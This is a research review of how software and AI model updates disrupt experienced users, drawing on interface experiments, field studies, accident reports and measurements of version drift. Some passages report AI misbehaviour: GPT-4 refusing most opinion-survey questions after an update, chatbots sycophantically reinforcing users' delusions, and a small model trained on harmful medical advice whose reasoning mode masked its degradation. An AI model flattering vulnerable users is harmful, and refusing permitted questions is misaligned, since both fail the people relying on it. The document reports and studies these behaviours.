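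Everyone switched menus halfway through. People who switched away from the fixed menu lost positions they had just learned, but they did no worse than people who switched to it. This is slight evidence against negative transfer, though 12 tasks may have been too few for anyone to learn the positions well. Most participants (81%) preferred the fixed menu, in effect including many for whom it was no longer faster.

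Fixed positions seem to matter more as people practise. Sears and Shneiderman describe a 1987 experiment by Somberg, who compared a menu whose items stayed in place with three whose items moved between selections. At first, people were fastest with alphabetical order or with the most likely items at the top. After practice, they were fastest with constant positions, the only ones they could memorise. This indirectly supports the prediction that practised users lose the most when an interface changes.

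Moving items around can help when users have little chance of memorising where they are. In a 1985 study by Greenberg and Witten, people looked up names in a telephone directory faster when its structure shortened the path to frequently used names than when the structure was fixed. Few users could have learned where everything was in the directory anyway.

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) tried to reproduce the demands of real software by using a sequence of menu choices from 20 weeks of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word. To keep people's knowledge of Word from affecting the results, they relabelled the menus, so that "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities. Each menu had a top section with room for four items, which never changed in the fixed version, were chosen by the software in the adaptive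 version (two for recent use and two for frequent use), and were chosen by the user in the third. Each of 27 people made the same 200 selections twice with each version.

| Average time for 200 selections | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | 327 seconds | 307 seconds |
| Adaptive menu | 354 seconds | 332 seconds |
| User-arranged menu | 411 seconds, before arranging | 319 seconds, after arranging |

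In the second run, people were 25 seconds slower with the adaptive menu than with the fixed one, a difference of about 8%, or an eighth of a second per selection. Practice made people faster with both menus but did little to narrow the gap, which had been 27 seconds in the first run. Some of the slowdown may last as long as a system keeps changing.

The fixed menu that beat the adaptive one had an unusual advantage, though. Findlater and McGrenere had filled its top section with the four items they knew would come up most often, which a software designer can't normally know. The adaptive menu started with the same four, so it had little room to do better. A more realistic comparison is with the user-arranged menu in its first run, when the top section was still empty and it worked like an ordinary Word menu, the kind people actually had. By subtraction, people were 57 seconds faster with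 the adaptive menu than with that one.

People's preferences among the menus had little to do with which was fastest. Of the 27 participants, 15 preferred the menu they had arranged themselves, 8 the adaptive menu and 4 the fixed menu. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with their own arrangement, although it was never significantly faster than the fixed menu. Fifteen called the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained that it was inconsistent. If this also holds for chatbots, complaints after an update, or a lack of them, are weak evidence of whether users lost time.

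People also needed some experience to see the benefit of arranging a menu themselves. Five of the 27 participants either did not customize the user-arranged menu or failed to set it up properly, and four of those five had tried it before the other two menus.

### Accuracy and predictability

An adaptive menu can frustrate users because it often guesses wrong or because they can't tell when it will guess right. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied accuracy and predictability separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They defined accuracy as the percentage of the time that the adaptive part of the screen contained the button a person needed. They called a system predictable if it followed a strategy that users could easily model.

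Gajos and colleagues had 23 people look for buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar in the top right corner held copies of eight buttons from the menus, while the originals stayed where they were. The predictable version of the toolbar always showed the eight most recently used buttons. The other version changed at random, although the researchers had arranged the sequence in advance to control how often it would include the right button. Each person made 60 selections with each of the four combinations of predictability and accuracy (how often the toolbar held the right button). The ratings below run from 1 to 7.

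| Toolbar | Time for the set | Toolbar use when it had the button | Knew when it would help | Frustrating | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 1.95 | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 2.64 | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 3.24 | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 4.24 | 2.73 | 5.05 |

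People finished about 20 seconds (roughly 10%) sooner with the more accurate toolbars, but greater predictability did not make them faster. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to improve satisfaction and toolbar use more than accuracy would, but they found the opposite. People found a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right half the time.

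Predictability improved people's ratings of how well they knew when the toolbar would contain what they needed, but accuracy had no significant effect on those ratings. Both made people feel more in control. Eye tracking of 16 people in a few extra trials hinted at the same effect of predictability in behaviour. When people looked at the random toolbar, they failed to find what they needed 41% of the time, compared with 34% for the predictable one. Someone with no idea of the toolbar's contents would have failed 40% of the time. People also tended to assume that the random toolbar was acting with a purpose, such as trying to guess what they wanted.

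This suggests that an update that makes a model more accurate may be worth having even if users become less able to predict what it will do. But a wrong guess did little harm in this experiment, because a person could see at a glance that the button was missing and use the original instead, whereas the office worker has to open a contract to find out whether a renewal date is wrong.

When checking is slow, predictable errors save time because people know what to check. Suppose one model gets 10 contracts in 100 wrong, and they are the 10 that state the notice period in working days, which the office worker can spot at once. Another model gets only six wrong, but they could be any of the 100. If a check takes two minutes, she can catch every error in 20 minutes with the first model. With the second, which is more accurate on average, she has to spend 200 minutes or risk missing errors.

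The experiment also provides little evidence of how much switching between toolbars disrupts people. Participants used the four versions in different orders, and Gajos and colleagues averaged the results over those orders to compare the toolbars fairly, which hid any disruption from switching.

### What an hour of timed selections leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, participants knew exactly what to find and learned immediately whether they had found it. Raissi and colleagues' tablet beeped, and Findlater and McGrenere's program put a red cross beside the instruction until the participant chose correctly. An outdated habit could therefore delay them by only a second or two, and nobody could finish a session with an undetected mistake. The quality of the work also could not decline, as a summary's can, because tapping the hat always produces the same result.

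The participants also had little time to form habits. Apart from the phone typists, most had learned the original system less than an hour before it changed, so these studies barely test the prediction that practised users lose most. Everyone Raissi and colleagues interviewed reported noticing interference only in skills they had worked to master, such as fast typing or programming, and not in casual activities like browsing the web. If the same is true of chatbots, an occasional user may hardly notice an update that upsets someone who has spent months refining a prompt.

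Most sessions ended within an hour or two, before participants had slept. In their review of earlier work, Raissi and colleagues note that sleep helps consolidate a skill, and that an original response is more likely to return after a long rest than after a short one. A typist who adapts to the swapped keys within ten minutes might therefore reach for E in its old position the next morning. The single-session experiments could not detect such a relapse, so they may underestimate recovery time even for keyboards.

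The slowdowns were also tiny. The largest average slowdown in the tablet experiment was 170 milliseconds, so a person would need about 350 taps to lose one minute. A chatbot user can lose a minute by rewriting one prompt and waiting for a second answer.

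## Field evidence from software redesigns, aircraft and cars

Field researchers have mostly asked people what they noticed after a change and how they felt about it, and have rarely timed them as they worked. Field studies are therefore better evidence of how long people keep encountering changes than of how much speed or accuracy they lose.

Vitale, McGrenere and colleagues (2017), in *High Costs and Small Benefits*, followed 14 people in France and Italy who upgraded the operating system on their own computers or phones. The researchers watched each installation, then asked participants to keep a daily diary for four weeks of any changes they attributed to the upgrade. The diaries contained 125 changes, of which the researchers classed 62 as negative, 34 as neutral and 29 as positive. Participants also described 42 effects on their lives, including 19 of lost time, 17 of changed habits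 and only four of saved time. So people do seem to suffer a performance dip in real use, though the researchers didn't measure how much time they lost.

Participants noticed 63% of the changes in the first week and 81% by the end of the second. Five people were still finding new ones in the fourth week. They discovered changes slowly even though they all knew about the upgrade, having sat through an installation that averaged two hours. At the same pace, a ChatGPT user in early 2026 would still have been finding changes from one update when the next arrived. An operating system has more parts to change than a chat box, but its changes are also easier to see.

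The drop in reports after the second week doesn't prove that people had recovered, because they may have already found all the changes or grown tired of the diary. Some no longer knew whether a change came from the upgrade, and one participant couldn't tell whether he had got used to the changes or whether they had never mattered much.

People's overall opinions of the upgrade were a poor measure of this disruption. At the end of the study, 12 of the 14 participants could readily name their biggest frustration and nine could not name a useful new feature, yet eight thought the upgrade had been worth it. One of those eight had seen the installation fail and didn't think the system had improved significantly.

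### Dislike of the change itself

Companies tend to track user satisfaction after a redesign, but satisfaction can fall for reasons unrelated to lost time. In *Minimizing Change Aversion for the Google Drive Launch*, Sedley and Müller (2013) explain change aversion with two older psychological findings. People dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining its equivalent, and they come to like things through repeated exposure. A redesign takes away something familiar, so even a better version starts at a disadvantage. If this is right, satisfaction should fall at launch, then rise and level off above or below where it started.

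Google began replacing its Docs List, a page listing a user's files, with Google Drive in May 2012. It took ten measures to soften the change, including warning users in advance, explaining the benefits, letting people switch between the old and new versions, and telling them which problems it had fixed. Throughout the launch, random samples of users rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. Sedley and Müller report that the launch produced no aversion and that users viewed it significantly more positively than earlier redesigns without these measures.

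However, Sedley and Müller publish no scores, so their paper doesn't show how far satisfaction usually falls or how many weeks it takes to recover. Forecasting the reaction to an AI update would require both figures. The paper also doesn't show which of the ten measures worked, or whether people just liked Drive better than what it replaced. They call for controlled experiments on each measure.

The design consultant Jared Spool rejects the idea of change aversion. In *Google's Take on "Change Aversion" Misses the Point* (2012), a reply to an earlier post by Sedley, he argued that people love change and gave the example of a teenager with her first phone. Sedley and Müller exclude such cases, since someone getting a first phone loses nothing. Spool's later argument is harder to dismiss. In *Users Don't Hate Change. They Hate Our Design Choices*, he reports that his firm studied hundreds of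 launches and found that people were upset because the change surprised them, they could see no benefit in it, or the skills they had mastered no longer helped. He gives no figures for these findings either.

The two sides disagree about whether complaints reflect lost performance. Spool thinks they largely do, because people object to wasting skills they worked to learn. Sedley and Müller think some people would complain even if they lost nothing by switching. Sedley's *Change aversion*, an essay for Google's venture capital arm, GV, defines change aversion as a short-term reaction. That definition excludes lasting dislike, so a provider can't diagnose change aversion until it sees whether the complaints fade.

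Spool also recommends splitting a redesign into changes too small to notice, such as new colours one week and new fonts the next. This is sensible for fonts, but it would be bad advice for an update that changes which answers a chatbot gets wrong, because users need to notice that.

### Refusing the next update

A bad update can affect people's behaviour long after they have relearned the software. For *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students without technical backgrounds about the Windows software they used. Many brought up iTunes 11, a version of Apple's music program that had removed the permanent navigation bar on the left of the screen. People had installed it without knowing that the layout would change. Some then became wary of all iTunes updates, and one woman refused them all after an update stopped her from managing her old iPod.

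People who refused iTunes updates to avoid a new layout also missed the security fixes Apple included in them. Version 10.7 alone fixed 163 flaws.

One interview describes negative transfer fairly clearly. A woman who had used the same programs for 15 years worked with keyboard shortcuts, which new versions occasionally changed. Like the other interviewees, she was describing events from memory, and Vaniea and colleagues did not measure anyone's performance.

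People who don't refuse an update often put it off. Vitale and colleagues collected installation records from 65 Mac users, who installed major upgrades an average of 80 days after release and minor ones after 16. The medians were 46 and 8 days, so a few people waited a very long time. About half gave themselves the top rating for technical skill, and less skilled users probably wait longer.

Delaying an update lets people install it in a quiet week, read other people's complaints first and wait for the worst faults to be fixed. ChatGPT subscribers cannot delay updates, but if a bad one makes them wary, they can check more answers, use the product less or move to a competitor. Developers can delay by staying on a dated model snapshot, much like the Mac users, though the change may be larger when it comes.

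### Updates that people welcome

Some experiments point the other way. In *The role of software updates in information systems continuance*, Fleischmann, Hess and colleagues (2016) asked people to format a text for 20 minutes in a simple word processor built for the study. They analysed the answers of 132 participants, nearly all students. Everyone began with one formatting tool. One group received three more tools after ten minutes, and another received them one at a time after five, ten and fifteen minutes. Two other groups saw notices on the same schedules announcing improvements to security, speed and stability, although the program did not change. A control group received no new tools or notices. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they intended to keep using the program.

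Both groups that got new tools were keener to continue than the control group, which is unsurprising because they finished with four tools and the control group had only one. *Keeping Software Users on Board* (Amirpur, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2015) had used a fairer comparison, in which the 27 people in the control group had all four tools from the start. A single update still raised people's intention to continue, even though those who received it had spent half the session with fewer tools. The researchers' explanation is that people judge software against their expectations, so an unexpected addition pleases them.

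In a third experiment, reported in *Gains and Losses in Functionality* (2015), Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues had 178 people read about Tom, a student who spends eight weeks writing a term paper in a fictional program. In one version, the program has a spelling and grammar checker throughout. In another, an update adds the checker after four weeks, and in the last, an update removes it. Participants then judged whether Tom would want to keep using the program.

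| Experiment | What happened | Compared with | Difference in intention to continue (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleischmann, Hess and colleagues | Three tools added in one update | One tool throughout | +0.62 |
| | Three tools added in three updates | One tool throughout | +1.14 |
| Amirpur and colleagues | Three tools added in one update | All four tools throughout | +0.51 |
| | Three tools added in three updates | All four tools throughout | +0.25 (not significant) |
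| Fleischmann, Grupp and colleagues | Checker added | Checker throughout | Novices +0.80, experts −0.46 |
| | Checker removed | Checker throughout | Novices −1.23, experts −1.89 |

The results on update frequency conflict. Splitting the additions into three updates produced the best score in the 2016 experiment, but in Amirpur and colleagues' experiment it seemed to remove most of the benefit. Both experiments had about 30 people per group and 20-minute sessions, so neither result is much help to a provider deciding between monthly and quarterly releases.

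Losing the checker had a larger effect than gaining it, and experts reacted worse than novices to both changes. This fits only loosely with the prediction that practised users lose most, because the experts were people who rated themselves above the median for knowledge of word processors, and they were guessing at the intentions of an imaginary student. Their negative reaction to gaining the checker was also significant only by a lenient statistical test. In a similar experiment with 149 people, reported in *The Role of Resistance to Change in Software Updates’ Impact*, Grupp, Wallbach and Croitor (2020) found that new features raised intention among people who were less resistant to change, but not among the more resistant.

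The notices about imaginary improvements come close to a direct test of change aversion, since they required only a click. Compared with the control group, satisfaction fell by 0.80 points among people who saw all three improvements announced together, though this too was statistically significant only by a lenient test. It fell by 0.22 points among those who saw three separate notices, which was not significant. If interruptions were the cause, three should have annoyed people more than one, so the larger drop may well be due to chance.

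Vitale and colleagues argue that an experiment by Fleischmann's group is hard to generalise from because it was very narrow and relied on a hypothetical scenario. The criticism is fair, but the favourable and unfavourable results may both be right, because they concern different kinds of change. In the word processor experiments, an update added tools and left the existing ones alone, so participants had no old habit to unlearn, whereas the iTunes update removed something people relied on. Similarly, in Vitale and colleagues' diaries, new features were the largest group of positive changes (13 of 29), and lost settings were the largest group of negative ones (12 of 62).

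A new AI model usually both adds abilities and replaces behaviour that people had learned. Users who protested at the loss of GPT-4o had plenty of new features. How people react to losing something is therefore the better guide to how experienced users will respond, though the pleasure of an unexpected addition may be the better guide for beginners.

### The same controls, different behaviour

In all these software cases, people could see that a button had gone or a tool had appeared. Changes to aircraft and cars are closer to AI updates, because the controls can stay where they are while the machine responds differently.

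In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots and their flight computers. They used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on. They traced these surprises to a combination of machines that can act without an immediate command, operators who only partly understand how the machines work, and displays that give little sign of what the machine is about to do. Often the machine has several modes, and the same input means different things in each. On early Airbus A320s, for instance, entering 33 on one dial commanded a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode and at 3,300 feet per minute in another.

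A chatbot user faces a similar problem when routing sends a message to a different model. But a pilot can look up the aircraft's modes in the manual and see the current one on a cockpit display, and the modes will work the same way next month.

The 1989 air accident at Kegworth, England, shows how knowledge from one machine can mislead people on another, although it was not an automation surprise in this sense. Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, gives the findings of the official investigation, which he led. The aircraft was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelt burning. They decided within about 20 seconds that the fault was in the right engine, throttled it back, and later shut it down. The left engine failed during the approach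 to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

After the Kegworth crash, the commander said he had suspected the right engine because he thought smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and he believed that the cabin's air came mostly from that engine. On the 737-400, some of it came from the left engine. Trimble notes that the commander's reasoning might have suited "other aircraft he had flown", without singling out earlier 737s, but doubts that he had time to be much influenced by it before he acted. Trimble thinks it more likely that the commander accepted the first officer's judgement. Writers often go further than Trimble and retell Kegworth as a story about pilots who applied what they knew of older 737s.

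The vibration gauge is better evidence of an outdated habit. Within two seconds, the gauge for the left engine reached the top of its scale and stayed there for about three minutes. Neither pilot seems to have noticed. The commander apparently knew that older vibration gauges performed poorly, probably from flying the DC-9, an airliner from a different manufacturer. The gauges on the 737-400 were much better, but his training on the aircraft had not drawn his attention to the improvement. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, he had flown 13,180 hours, only 765 of them (about 6%) on the 737-300 and 737-400.

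The commander may have made the opposite mistake from the office worker who wrongly trusted her renewal dates, by continuing to ignore an instrument that had become reliable. In an office, unnecessary distrust usually wastes only time, as when someone keeps checking notice periods that the new model always gets right. In the cockpit, it may have deprived the crew of their best chance of finding the fault.

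Misleading feedback then made the mistake harder to correct. The noise and shuddering stopped when the pilots throttled back the healthy engine, which persuaded them that they had chosen correctly. Trimble thinks this probably happened because they had also disconnected the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Chatbot users can be misled in a similar way. Someone who rewords a prompt after an update and gets a better answer may credit the new wording, although the model might have answered the old prompt just as well on a second try.

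Still, Trimble attributes the wrong diagnosis mainly to haste. His summary lists five contributing factors, and knowledge carried over from another aircraft is not among them. Kegworth is therefore weaker evidence of negative transfer than the factory accident that Besnard and Cacitti studied.

A 2018 change to Tesla's Model 3 is a closer parallel, because the manufacturer altered a machine that people already owned. In May, the magazine *Consumer Reports* found that the car needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla then revised the anti-lock brake software and sent it to cars by wireless download. When the magazine repeated its test, the car stopped in 133 feet, an eighth less than before, although the brake pedal had not changed.

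By the rule count, this update should have disrupted hardly anyone. Drivers still needed to press the pedal as hard as possible in an emergency, and those who kept allowing for the longer stopping distance would have had room to spare. An update that lengthened the stopping distance by 19 feet would have been just as large a change and looked the same to the driver, but it would have made the old following distance too short. Since most drivers seldom brake that hard, they might not have found out for months. The effect of an AI update also depends on whether the user's old habit is still safe and how soon the user would learn that it isn't.

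However, the magazine measured stops made by trained testers on a track, so its results can't show whether ordinary drivers changed how closely they followed other cars, or even knew about the update.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Field studies are voluntary, and the people a change would hurt most may decline to take part. Vitale and colleagues needed three months to recruit their 14 participants, partly because others feared that an upgrade would interfere with their work before a deadline. The diaries may therefore understate the disruption. But a daily email asking about changes probably led participants to notice things they would otherwise have ignored and to blame the upgrade for them.

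Satisfaction surveys have a related problem, which Sedley and Müller acknowledge when they ask for research on people who don't respond. Suppose that after a redesign 80 users in 100 rate a product 6 out of 7 and the other 20 rate it 2, for an average of 5.2. If the unhappy 20 leave, the average in the next survey is 6, and the dislike seems to have faded even though nobody has changed their mind.

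Field studies also often lack a baseline. Participants in the diary study reported lost time, but without a record of how long their tasks took before the upgrade, we can't tell how much time they lost or when they got back to their old speed. Interviews can't supply these measurements. Vaniea and Rashidi, in *Tales of Software Updates*, collected two contrasting stories about updates from each of 307 people. This is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

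Accidents are the most selective evidence, because investigators study only cases where something went wrong. Pilots must often be right to rely on what they learned in an earlier aircraft, but no one writes a report about those flights. The Kegworth crash alone isn't enough to estimate the risk from old habits. That would require knowing how many pilots distrusted the new vibration gauges and landed safely, and how many made the same kind of mistake without ever having flown an aircraft with the old gauges.

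## How much model behaviour shifts between versions

To predict how much users will have to relearn after an update, researchers need to measure how much the model has changed. Average accuracy is a poor measure because answers that improve cancel out answers that get worse. Researchers therefore count negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They also calculate a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

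Suppose the old model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 85, but both models get only 70 of the same questions right. The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. The new model fixes 15 errors and makes ten new ones, so accuracy rises by five points, but users lose ten correct answers they could rely on before.

A score is hard to interpret without the two models' accuracies. Here the old model got 80 of 100 questions right and the new model got 85. The new model must therefore have got at least 65 of the old model's 80 right, so the score couldn't have been lower than 0.81. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would get about 85% of those 80 questions right, for a score of 0.85. The actual score of 0.875 is only slightly higher.

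*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measured compatibility between old and new versions of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on three high-stakes tasks. Retraining raised overall performance, but compatibility scores fell as low as 0.40, meaning the new classifier got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. If accuracy rises, a score of 0.40 is possible only when the old model was right at most 62.5% of the time, so a good chatbot doing routine work is unlikely to score so low.

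### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known measurements of change in a language model come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The researchers asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, half of which were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

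Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the tests didn't show a loss of ability. The detailed results largely support them. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and calling every number composite would score 50% on such a list without any arithmetic. It had also stopped working through the problem in steps, although the prompt asked it to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The March version scored only 59.6% when the prompt didn't ask for steps. Most of its advantage therefore came from the request for steps, which no longer had any effect in June.

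The programming results show the same thing more clearly. Chen and colleagues sent each model's code directly to an automatic judge. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs passed. In June only 10% did, because the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. With the marks removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The update would have given better code to people who copied it from the screen, but it would have nearly broken software that ran the output automatically.

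For that second user, changed behaviour was as disruptive as lost ability, at least at first. But a user can recover from changed behaviour by rewording the prompt or adding a line of code that strips out the marks, while practice can't restore an ability the model has lost.

A model's answers can change more than its accuracy does. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. New errors outnumbered fixes by 4.2 points, and the two together can't exceed 12.2 points, so GPT-4 went from right to wrong on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions. The compatibility score, which is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct, was therefore between about 0.91 and 0.95.

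Chen and colleagues chose their tasks to show that large shifts could happen, and didn't claim that the tasks represented ordinary use. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to 21 sets of test questions daily and monthly, found that most shifts were small (below 5%, according to Chen and colleagues).

### Correct answers that new versions lose

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips between successive versions of four families of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The table converts their results into compatibility scores and gives the percentage-point change in accuracy in brackets.

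| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.71 (+2.1) | 0.97 (+3.1) | 0.95 (+7.5) | 0.86 (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.71 (−0.6) | 0.92 (+4.8) | 0.80 (+23.6) | 0.90 (+2.2) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 0.72 (+1.8) | 0.76 (+12.7) | 0.45 (+1.8) | 0.86 (+9.4) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 0.73 (+8.2) | 0.96 (+9.2) | 0.94 (+19.6) | 0.88 (+8.5) |
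| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 0.75 (+14.2) | 0.95 (+35.6) | 0.82 (+32.0) | 0.87 (+15.0) |

The change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the old model's correct answers the new model also gets right. On the multiple-choice test, the five updates changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +14.2 points, but each new model kept 71% to 75% of the old model's correct answers. Qwen2.5 got 1,245 of the 3,000 questions right. Its successor got 365 of those wrong but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, so roughly a quarter of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, for a net gain of 2.1 points.

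Some of the correct answers that were lost were probably lucky guesses that didn't repeat. On GPQA, a harder multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5 got 147 of 448 questions right, compared with about 112 expected from random guessing. Qwen3 got 61 of those 147 wrong. Users couldn't have learned to rely on lucky guesses, so the flip rate overstates how much they would have had to relearn.

The models also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off step-by-step reasoning in the one model that offered it. The strongest current models make far fewer errors on such tests, which limits how many correct answers an update can lose. If accuracy on a 100-question test rises from 97% to 98%, the new model can fail at most two of the 97 questions that the old model answered correctly, so the compatibility score is at least about 0.98. Experienced users would still have stopped checking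 those two answers.

How much a user has to relearn also depends on whether the lost answers have anything in common. If all ten lost answers in the worked example involve dates, the user needs one new rule, but if they are scattered, the user can't use a rule to identify them. The compatibility score is 0.875 in both cases.

Sheng and Lu mainly asked whether software could pick out the lost answers. They tried signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two models' probabilities, but no signal worked best for every task or every update. On the main multiple-choice test, ranking answers by the new model's confidence rated a lost answer as riskier than a retained one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But that test used only questions the old model had got right. Users have no answer key to pick out those questions, so testing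 on all the questions is closer to real use, and there the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

Low confidence in the old model predicted lost answers fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but little better than guessing on HumanEval, a programming test. A programmer who double-checked only the kinds of problem the old model struggled with would therefore miss many of the new errors. However, these signals are statistical, and a person might notice a pattern they don't capture, such as every lost answer coming from a scanned contract.

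### Prompts written for an older model

A stored prompt is a written task model that contains the wording that worked, corrections for the old model's faults and the output format that the next step needs. It is incomplete because people don't write instructions for what the model already does without being asked. If the old model always put monthly figures in date order, the prompt probably doesn't mention the order. When a new model leaves them unsorted, the prompt no longer produces the right output, even though its instructions are still correct.

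In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe this happening at their company, Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and moved to GPT-4.5-preview, then to GPT-4.1, as OpenAI withdrew the older models. OpenAI gave a year's notice for GPT-4-32k but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. The original prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

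Many of the failures involved what the prompts had left unsaid. When asked about a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 often omitted the command that sorts results. It was less likely to infer which data a vague question was about, and it changed column names so that they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview had further formatting problems, such as adding a remark that it could not find something, which the next program couldn't interpret. OpenAI had warned in its guide that with GPT-4.1, "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". A model that follows instructions more closely can therefore break a prompt that relied on the old model to infer what was left out.

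Each question put to Tursio's software triggers an average of 33 calls to a language model. If 2% of those calls went wrong independently of one another, 49% of questions would involve at least one error (1 − 0.98³³). If the 2% rate came from tests of whole questions instead, only 2% of questions would fail. A model change that is trivial for a person asking one question at a time can therefore be serious for a company that chains dozens of calls together.

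Tripathi and colleagues fixed the failures by spelling out what their prompts had left implicit. One simplified old prompt, which extracted filters from a question, had three short instructions and some examples. The new one has eight formatting rules, including what to return if there are no filters and when to infer a column that the question doesn't name. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This shows that the failures could be fixed, but a perfect score is less impressive when engineers rewrite prompts until the tests pass. The team acknowledges that such tests protect only the current workload, and wrote another 110 questions to prepare for future migrations.

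When a model update breaks a stored prompt, performance stays low until someone notices and edits the prompt, then recovers in a single step. The recovery curves from the interface experiments look different, since a typist who presses the wrong key starts adjusting at once. For an organisation with hundreds of saved prompts, the time it takes to find the broken ones may matter more than the time it takes to fix them.

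An update can also make a failing prompt work better. Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made program that used a language model to search Wikipedia and required replies in a fixed format. In March, GPT-4 often ignored the format, and only 1.2% of the program's final answers matched the correct ones. In June, 37.8% did with the same prompt. With GPT-3.5, the program got worse over the same three months.

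### Tone, refusals and instructions

Accuracy scores miss much of what users notice. Between March and June 2023, the share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its refusals of sensitive questions often shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology. When asked to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, mainly because it began to capitalise the word. A program looking for the exact text would fail almost every time, though a reader would hardly notice the capital letter.

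More recent work has found shifts in how chatbots treat vulnerable people. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations in which a chatbot might reinforce a user's delusions, found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and less likely to reinforce the delusion or escalate the conversation. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly at the beginning of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly at the end. Someone used to GPT-4o could well have noticed that change, but a comparison of average rates would have missed it. GPT-5 still did at least one sycophantic thing in almost every reply, so some users may have noticed little difference in sycophancy.

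The same study found that a model could behave very differently in ChatGPT and through the API. Researchers usually measure models through the API, as Chen and colleagues did, so their results may be a poor guide to disruption in ChatGPT. The study also found that the API versions of both models changed dramatically between mid-August and early October 2025.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a similar result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

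Gradual shifts are harder to attribute to updates. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of people's conversations with GPT-4.1. When users were in distress, the share of replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred them elsewhere rose by 3.7 percentage points a week, or about 11 points between the first week and the last. The mix of users' emotional states didn't change detectably. But no evidence links the trend to a particular update, and people may have changed how they wrote in ways the study's categories didn't capture.

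Two users of one model can also experience an update differently if they use different settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on varying amounts of subtly harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A test at one reasoning level may therefore miss a change that users encounter at another, although this experiment involved artificial training of a small model rather than a provider's update.

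### Variation within one version

Language models can give different answers to the same question without any update, and users can easily mistake this for the effect of an update. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes variation between exact repeats of a prompt from variation caused by changing details that shouldn't matter. The office worker encounters both, since she pastes a different contract into the same prompt each time.

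*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 current models could answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Rare errors add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

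Models' answers are probably more stable in ordinary office work than in these tests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in an image. Still, the results show that one unexpected error doesn't prove the model was updated. Suppose an update raises the model's error rate on renewal dates from 1% to 5%. In 20 contracts, the office worker would have an 18% chance of finding at least one error before the update and a 64% chance after it. One wrong date should make her suspicious, but she would need more checks to be sure.

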